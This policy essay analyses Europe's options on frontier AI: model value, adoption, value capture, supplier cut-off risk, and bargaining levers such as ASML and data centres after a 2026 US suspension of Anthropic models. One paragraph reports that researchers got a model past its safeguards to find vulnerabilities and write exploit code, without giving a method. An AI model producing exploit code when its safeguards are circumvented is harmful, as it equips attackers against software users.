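Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that the advantage of using a frontier model is small. In their example of a tax authority looking for fraud, existing models can already compare declarations and flag odd ones, but officials still have to justify every decision in law and handle the appeals. A more capable model doesn't speed up that work much. Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx (2026), in *Europe's AI Strategy*, likewise think that the most capable models matter mainly for cybersecurity and research. They add that in June DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 24 cents per million tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.60. A weaker model may need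 more tokens or more attempts for the same job, so the real saving is probably smaller than these prices suggest.

Grimm, in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, argues instead that the lag matters, because a slightly better performance can win everything in a lawsuit, a financial market or a contest between two firms. No amount of prompting would have got GPT-4 to solve one of Paul Erdős's open mathematical problems, as newer models have. Yet Grimm doesn't want Europe to build its own frontier model. He argues that if second place earns nothing, European companies should import the best models rather than buy worse ones out of loyalty.

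A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. If better models multiply the value of AI in some job by g each year, a company that is L months behind loses this share of the value:

1 − g^(−L / 12)

| Yearly growth in value from better models | Loss with a 4-month lag | Loss with an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 6% | 11% |
| 2 times | 21% | 37% |
| 5.4 times | 43% | 68% |

The last row uses the growth in companies' spending on AI in the year to September 2026, from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). This figure is an upper limit, because much of the growth came from new customers rather than better models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo in effect argue that most jobs belong in the top row. They are probably right about invoices and tax returns, but the true figure for programming must be a good deal higher.

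### Do cheaper models catch up in usefulness?

Fogelson and colleagues offer a theory of which jobs belong where. They compare a developer with a fixed training budget to one whose budget grows exponentially. Both benefit equally from faster hardware and better methods, so the poorer one's effective compute grows by a factor a each year and the richer one's by a larger factor b. If P(C) is the performance that effective compute C buys, the gap after t years is

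P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

where C₀ is the compute both started with. On a measure with a maximum, this gap always closes in the end. On one without, it closes only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), which is extremely slow.

The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. The leading model makes half as many mistakes per step as the cheaper one, and over time both error rates fall tenfold.

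| | Leader, now | Cheaper model, now | Leader, later | Cheaper model, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per step | 0.5% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Success on a 100-step task | 61% | 37% | 95% | 90% |
| Steps completed with a 50% chance of success | 138 | 69 | 1,386 | 693 |

The gap falls from 24 percentage points to 5 for a customer who only ever needs 100 steps, but grows from 69 steps to 693 for one who wants to hand over the longest possible task. Fogelson and colleagues point out that chess has already reached the first situation, since a cheap phone beats any human player and a supercomputer can't do better than win.

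This supports the Bruegel view for routine work, with some reservations. Convergence may take many years, and the gap can widen before it narrows. The model also assumes that methods spread to everybody, so the leaders' secrecy would slow convergence. And the model doesn't cover jobs where only relative performance counts. A bank defending itself against hackers needs to be better than the hackers, however good its software was by last year's standards.

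### Which models customers pay for

Menlo Ventures estimates that the leading labs receive 69% of companies' spending on deployed AI, up from 50% a year earlier, while open-weight models account for 4% of spending and 19% of use. If both shares describe the same market, customers pay five to six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open-weight ones. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but the data vendor YipitData also found minimal spending on open-weight models, even among small firms that watch their costs. Spending figures do understate the use of open-weight models, because anyone can download them for free.

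The leading labs also sell cheap models, so they can have a large share of the market without their newest models having one. In October, the top ranges from OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5% of spending on models by American customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that when Anthropic's Fable 5 had been on sale for a month, it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. Fable 5 cost twice as much as OpenAI's best model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes companies that make a cheaper model the default for all staff.

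So customers pay a lot for very good models and often decline to pay extra for the best. This helps Europe less than it might, because Mistral Large 4 scores 33 points below Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, while Opus scores only six below Fable 5.2.

These figures are also a poor guide to ordinary firms, because 1% of businesses, mostly venture-funded technology and finance companies, provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in Kharazian's data. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects such work to go to faster, cheaper models. European suppliers have a better chance in customer service than in programming.

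New models sometimes create new demand. According to Menlo, traffic from AI agents on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, tripled in the week after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Agents now generate 80% of the tokens on the service. A European developer six months behind would have entered that market after the first suppliers had won their customers.

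### Adoption in European firms

If most of the gains come from using AI, Europe's slow adoption is a bigger problem than its lack of a frontier lab. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports Eurostat's finding that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021. The share was 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. Companies in both countries can buy the same models, so something other than access must explain the difference.

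Later figures are higher but measure different things. In an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, 42% of small and medium-sized firms used AI or automated management tools, most of them in a limited and experimental way (The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026)). That month, 56.8% of Ramp's American customers paid for AI, but Benaich (2026) warns in *AI adoption in 2026* against comparing payments with survey answers.

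Only 21% of the EU companies that use generative AI have seen a benefit so far, according to Euronews' *IA générative* (2026). Calcara describes firms stuck in trials that never reach their main operations, and says European workers use AI much less often than Americans do. This evidence fits the argument that organisation is the bottleneck, but it also fits the possibility that some firms tried weak models and would have got more from better ones.

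*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, found that AI adoption is associated with higher labour productivity. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, two uses that suit specialised models. The study's fixed-effects regression removes differences that stay constant over time, but it can't rule out that firms whose productivity was already rising adopted AI sooner. Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski (2026), drawing on a European Investment Bank report, expect Europe's industrial base to gain a lot as AI spreads, even though Europe imports much of the technology.

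### Who captures the value

When a European application runs on an American model, part of every sale goes to the United States. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect that part to shrink because customers can switch models easily, which forces the labs to compete on price and keep spending what they earn on the next training run. The companies that reorganise work around AI would then keep most of the gain. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its profits trying to stay ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980.

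So far the labs have done better than that. By Menlo's count, companies spent $177 billion on deployed AI, and about $122 billion of it (69%) went to the labs. The labs also sell their own applications. Their coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while all other coding products together grew to $10 billion. *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) describes Anthropic moving into Lovable's market. A supplier that sees which applications sell best can build its own versions and pay less for the model than its customers do.

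Independent applications can still be worth a lot. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues point to SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a programming tool whose own model is adapted from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A European company could have built such a tool, since the weights were available to everyone. Spending figures also leave out the value users get beyond the price they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that value at $172 billion a year for American consumers. A European manufacturer that uses AI to halve its design time keeps most of the benefit, wherever the model comes from. European software companies that compete directly with the labs are in a much weaker position.

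### If the supplier cuts off the model

An application stops working when its model becomes unavailable, as customers of two Anthropic models found in June. *AI Access as a Geopolitical Risk* (2026), by the American consultancy APCO, asks what would stop this president or a later one from restricting other widely used models. Such a restriction would be a problem for Lovable but not for a hospital that runs screening software on its own computers, so specialised models are safer as well as cheaper.

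Advocates of the application strategy reply that firms can switch models. In a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three model families. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian judges that switching costs between the two companies' coding tools are minimal. Switching the model in a regulated product is harder because the maker may have to retest the product and get a new approval.

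Being able to switch suppliers protects a company well against a price rise or a technical failure at one of them. It protects much less against a US export order, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all have to obey it. For that, the company needs a model from outside the United States or an open-weight model it has already downloaded. It also has to test its product on that model regularly, or it will discover the faults only when it has to switch. Calcara would make switching easier with open technical standards and rules that let firms take their data with them.

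Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that a coalition of countries fund an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep prices down and provide a fallback if access to American models failed. They think the coalition could afford this, but probably not a frontier model. Chinese open-weight models already serve both purposes at no cost to European taxpayers, so the coalition's model would be worth paying for mainly if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, or for customers who can't trust Chinese models.

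## Bargaining for access to American models

Even if the other four strategies succeed, most European organisations that want the best AI will have to buy access to it from an American company for some years. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, which showed these organisations how quickly they could lose that access. Europe has some power to bargain for safer terms, but its strongest threats would also badly damage Europe, and most of its other threats would take a year or more to work.

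### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was open to everyone. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, was limited to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an export control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

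The order cited national security and gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, though it says US government testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong. Other reports described a fear that a China-linked group might reach Mythos this way, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that they rest on anonymous sources.

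The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

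The practical damage in Europe was probably small, since customers had used the models for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. The political effect was much larger. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, answered that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the suspension as proof that the American "kill switch" is real. Its earlier examples are Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions.

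Reiners (2026) thinks in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Europeans overreacted. In his view, the US government panicked about a security report and used the only tool it had, and it could coerce allies in less self-destructive ways than shutting down its most profitable companies. Americans lost access too, which supports his view. But American organisations began to get Mythos 5 back on 26 June, while an EU spokesman confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had obtained the model after negotiations with Anthropic (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Even if nobody meant any harm, eleven weeks is a long time to wait for a tool that finds security flaws in your own software.

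### American rules since June

No American rule bars Europeans in general from models that are already on sale. Access is uncertain mostly for new models and those with dangerous cyber abilities. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before trusted partners get them. Compliance is voluntary, but OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted customers at the government's request. In July *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited sources who said that the government would start approving the partners that could use new models. A White House official denied this and said the decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

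The November rule that limits Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres covers chips, not models. It also restricts chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It does not restrict European customers, except data centres that rent a lot of capacity to Chinese firms. But the terms can change quickly. The Commerce Department filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th.

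In June, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American AI models (The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. Reiners reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that the EU wouldn't have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, he also asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but didn't get it.

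### What the Europe 2031 authors propose

*Europe 2031*, written by a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, appeared on 11 June, the day before the suspension. It assumes that Europe has lost the competition in language models. Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) concludes that Europe should try to be indispensable rather than "half-heartedly self-sufficient". Under its proposal, Europe would host about 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, up from 5%, and build much of it with American companies. In exchange, the infrastructure would stay under European jurisdiction and Europe would get guaranteed access to frontier models. The Netherlands, Germany and France would also form a coalition with countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

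The scenario warns of rationing, a different threat from the June suspension. By 2029, compute is so scarce that the United States rations it by country. Most of Europe falls into the second tier and loses half its allocation from American cloud companies. The EU tries to retaliate but lacks the votes, and in 2031 the White House demands control of ASML. These events are invented, so they aren't evidence that rationing will happen. But rationing could last for years, and a guarantee that would have prevented an 18-day suspension might not prevent it.

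### How soon a threat would hurt

How quickly a European measure starts to hurt matters nearly as much as how badly it hurts. Suppose that Washington restricts access for M months and gains G from it each month, in security or in compute for its own use. Europe answers with a measure that costs the United States D a month, but only after a delay of T months, and drops it when access returns. The restriction then costs Washington more than it gains only if

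D × (M − T) > G × M, so D / G > M / (M − T)

For a restriction that lasts a year:

| European measure | Delay | Monthly damage needed, relative to Washington's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting American data centres in Europe | none | 1.0 times |
| Stopping ASML's repairs and spare parts | 3 months | 1.3 times |
| EU anti-coercion measures | about 12 months | too late |
| Stopping deliveries of new ASML machines | 12 months or more | too late |
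| Refusing permits for new data centres | 2 years or more | too late |

The delays are rough assumptions, except for the anti-coercion measures, whose legal deadlines add up to about a year. Investors would react to an announcement long before any factory ran short of machines, so political pressure could start sooner than the table suggests. Even so, only the measure in the first row could have worked within 18 days.

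### ASML

ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC uses them to make chips for Nvidia. Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel also use them. The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, could block the export of new machines or stop the company from servicing those already in factories. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML can disable its most advanced machines remotely.

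Chatham House cites ASML as an example of how a middle power can gain influence by dominating one part of the supply chain. But a threat to withhold ASML's machines would be hard to target at the United States alone. Withholding them would first hurt chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and South Korea is supposed to be in the coalition. Europe would also lose its own supply of AI chips, since they come from the same factories. ASML had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, and the Netherlands would bear most of the loss unless other EU countries compensated it.

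Washington could also respond directly by blocking exports of the light sources for these machines, which ASML makes in San Diego. That would stop production for every customer. The American government has pressured the Dutch before, and they restricted ASML's sales to China largely at its urging. In the *Europe 2031* story, the Netherlands gives way again in 2028 because other member states offer it little support.

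ASML is useful mainly as a deterrent against a long and nearly complete cut-off from American models. Nobody in Washington would believe that the Dutch government would stop the world's chip production because access to a chatbot was suspended.

### Data centres on European soil

American companies need sites with electricity, which Europe can refuse to provide. If it refuses before construction, Europe loses investment and local computing capacity, and the companies can look for sites elsewhere. Frederike Kaltheuner, a critic of the scenario, points out that chips are so scarce that every gigawatt built in Europe is one not built in Virginia or the Gulf. Those places often have cheaper power and fewer planning rules, so Europe would have to offer tax breaks and other concessions before it had any leverage.

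Europe's position improves once a site is running, because the company can't move the building or its grid connection. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, a term from studies of mining and oil companies that found themselves paying higher taxes once their money was in the ground. How much would the American side lose if European governments shut these sites down? On the *Europe 2031* figures, Europe has 5% of the world's compute and the United States 80%. If American companies used every chip in Europe, the European sites would provide

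5 / (80 + 5) ≈ 6%

of their total. If Europe reached 15% in 2031 and the American share fell to 60%, the figure would be 20%. Losing a fifth of their compute would hurt the American labs badly, which is the best argument for the authors' plan.

But the same sites would be running models for European hospitals, banks and factories. Shutting down the sites would complete the cut-off that Europe was trying to prevent, at least until engineers could load other models onto the machines. American companies could also disable their software remotely. The French AI and Digital Council similarly concludes that hosting may help in negotiations but wouldn't stop Washington from switching off a service.

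### The single market

Europe could also exclude American AI from public contracts or put tariffs on American digital services. Its main legal tool for this is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the "trade bazooka" in the scenario. The Commission can take four months to investigate, member states then have up to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority, and the Commission has another six months to prepare measures. The instrument covers attempts to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The June order contained no demand of Europe, so the instrument probably wouldn't have covered it.

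Losing European customers may not hurt American labs much while compute is scarce. If Europe provides 20% of a lab's revenue and the lab can sell 80% of the freed-up computing capacity to others at the same price, it loses only 4% of its revenue. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, makes this argument about regulation in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. He says that the AI Act is based on the assumption that American developers don't want to lose the European market, but that they will have little reason to stay if compute becomes very scarce. Anthropic already pays a premium for chips at short notice, so he may be right for the next few years. European customers will matter more if supply catches up with demand.

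The threat to buy from China is more promising. Reiners recalls that the Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 because it feared losing the market to Huawei. The same reasoning applies to European customers who could turn to Kimi or Qwen. Washington wants its allies to use American technology, but a cut-off would give them a reason not to. Switching would give European customers weaker models and new security risks, but those who had prepared could do it within days. This is probably the most credible threat Europe has, because carrying it out would reduce the harm to Europe from a cut-off.

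### Regulation

Regulation gives Europe more leverage over companies than over governments. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The threat of such a fine could persuade a lab to treat European customers fairly, though an investigation and appeals could take years. But it couldn't have persuaded Anthropic to disobey a US export order. Banning a model would be even less useful, because Europe would be cutting off its own access.

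Washington could respond to harsher European enforcement with tariffs or chip export restrictions. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened both against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Europe could instead offer to relax some rules in exchange for access to American models, but it would give up protections it wants for other reasons.

Helping with safety may be a better offer. Leicht argued in February 2025 that a middle power should contribute something that gives its larger allies a reason to share security-relevant models. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to doing this. Anthropic had it test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, which gave the British government early access, but the suspension still applied to British users.

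### Pooling the threats

A coalition could combine several of these threats. Judith Dada, who co-wrote the scenario, outlined one in *The Economist* after the suspension. According to the Substack essay *The Future's Not Set*, she would pool ASML with South Korea's memory chips, Japan's chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Washington would find it harder to retaliate against all the members at once. Cutting the supply of memory chips would also have an effect sooner than cutting the supply of lithography machines, because Nvidia needs new memory for every chip it sells.

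Holding such a group together would be difficult. If each of the eight countries the authors name had a 90% chance of resisting a separate American offer, and the chances were independent, all eight would hold out only

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

of the time. The group could survive losing Norway, but hardly the Netherlands. Its members also compete for the same chips and data centres, as Kaltheuner points out, which gives Washington plenty to offer them. Brookings suggests a less confrontational form of cooperation, in which middle powers open their public contracts to one another's suppliers. That would build up alternatives to American technology, though slowly.

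### The critics and the authors' replies

Kaltheuner objects mainly that the plan would deepen the dependence it is meant to end. By her estimate, the data centres needed to reach 15% would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if they ran continuously, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Most of that capacity would run American models on American cloud services, and the American companies would still set the prices and terms. European robotics and industrial AI would need far less.

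She also doubts that the demand will appear. If models become interchangeable, frontier access will be cheap and Europe won't need to secure it. If the labs prevent this by locking customers into their products, Europe will have paid heavily to be locked in. She also makes a good point about the guarantee. In the scenario, Washington rations compute because it is scarce, and it would face the same pressure if it had signed an agreement. The scenario is therefore evidence against relying on a promise.

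Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, makes a similar objection to Leicht's proposal to combine American models with European manufacturing and industrial data. Leicht expects both sides to need each other, but Caffarra asks who will control the combined system. She expects the American labs to keep most of the value, as American companies did in cloud computing. Leicht's argument doesn't rule that out, though a manufacturer that can switch models has more protection than Caffarra acknowledges.

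In a response to *Europe 2031*, foreign-policy researcher Sarah Weiler objects that it treats one possible future as enough to settle policy. She argues that if rivals keep reproducing frontier models within months, being cut off from American models matters much less. A huge building programme might also weaken environmental and labour standards and speed up the development of dangerous AI. A commenter on her essay adds that the idea of a race ranks countries on a single scale, which gives little weight to Europe's wealth, industry and working relations with both Washington and Beijing. Even ASML appears in the scenario mainly as something for Washington to seize, though it could be Europe's best bargaining asset.

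Juijn accepts part of the criticism. He would prefer European-owned data centres but thinks they are "just not feasible anymore" on the necessary scale, so he sees American ones as a stopgap while Europe builds its own cloud industry. *Europe 2031* focuses on sovereignty deliberately, according to its website, because Europe can't reduce AI's other risks without some power of its own. The website also says that the AI industry provided no funding and that the story isn't a prediction. These are fair answers to Weiler, but they don't explain why Washington would keep its word when compute is scarce. Kaltheuner would build up European suppliers through public procurement and rules that make switching easier, but this does little for anyone who needs a frontier model in the next few years.

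### Terms that would make access safer

Europe would need agreements with both the American companies and their government. A contract with Anthropic can't override an American export order, but it can settle most other terms of access. Forethought argues that middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. That would mean the same release dates, prices and usage limits, plus reserved computing capacity that the lab can't move to other customers when chips run short.

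The most useful clause would give European customers, or a European operator, the right to take over the machines after a cut-off and run another model on them. This right wouldn't depend on goodwill in Washington, because the chips would already be in Europe. But it would be worthless unless European staff could run the site without the American company's software. The Commission has warned that the "sovereign cloud" services American companies now sell don't remove the risk of disruption.

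An agreement with the US government could address the problems with June's order, which arrived without warning or details and applied to every foreigner. The agreement would give vetted organisations in allied countries a standing licence, limit any emergency restriction to the dangerous function, and require written reasons. The restriction would lapse after, say, 14 days unless the government had shown its evidence to the allies. Anthropic would also have to know who its customers are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had kept a record of its users' nationalities in June, it could have continued serving everyone the order exempted.

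No legal form would fully guarantee Europe's access. A treaty needs approval from two thirds of the US Senate and would almost certainly contain an exception for national security. A president can withdraw from an executive agreement, and the Commerce Department can rewrite its regulations within days. Europe should therefore not hand over everything at the start. It could release sites and electricity in stages, each conditional on continued access, and make the electricity contracts renewable every few years so that American companies always had something to lose. That would also give them a reason to lobby Washington on Europe's behalf, as long as they had nowhere better to build.
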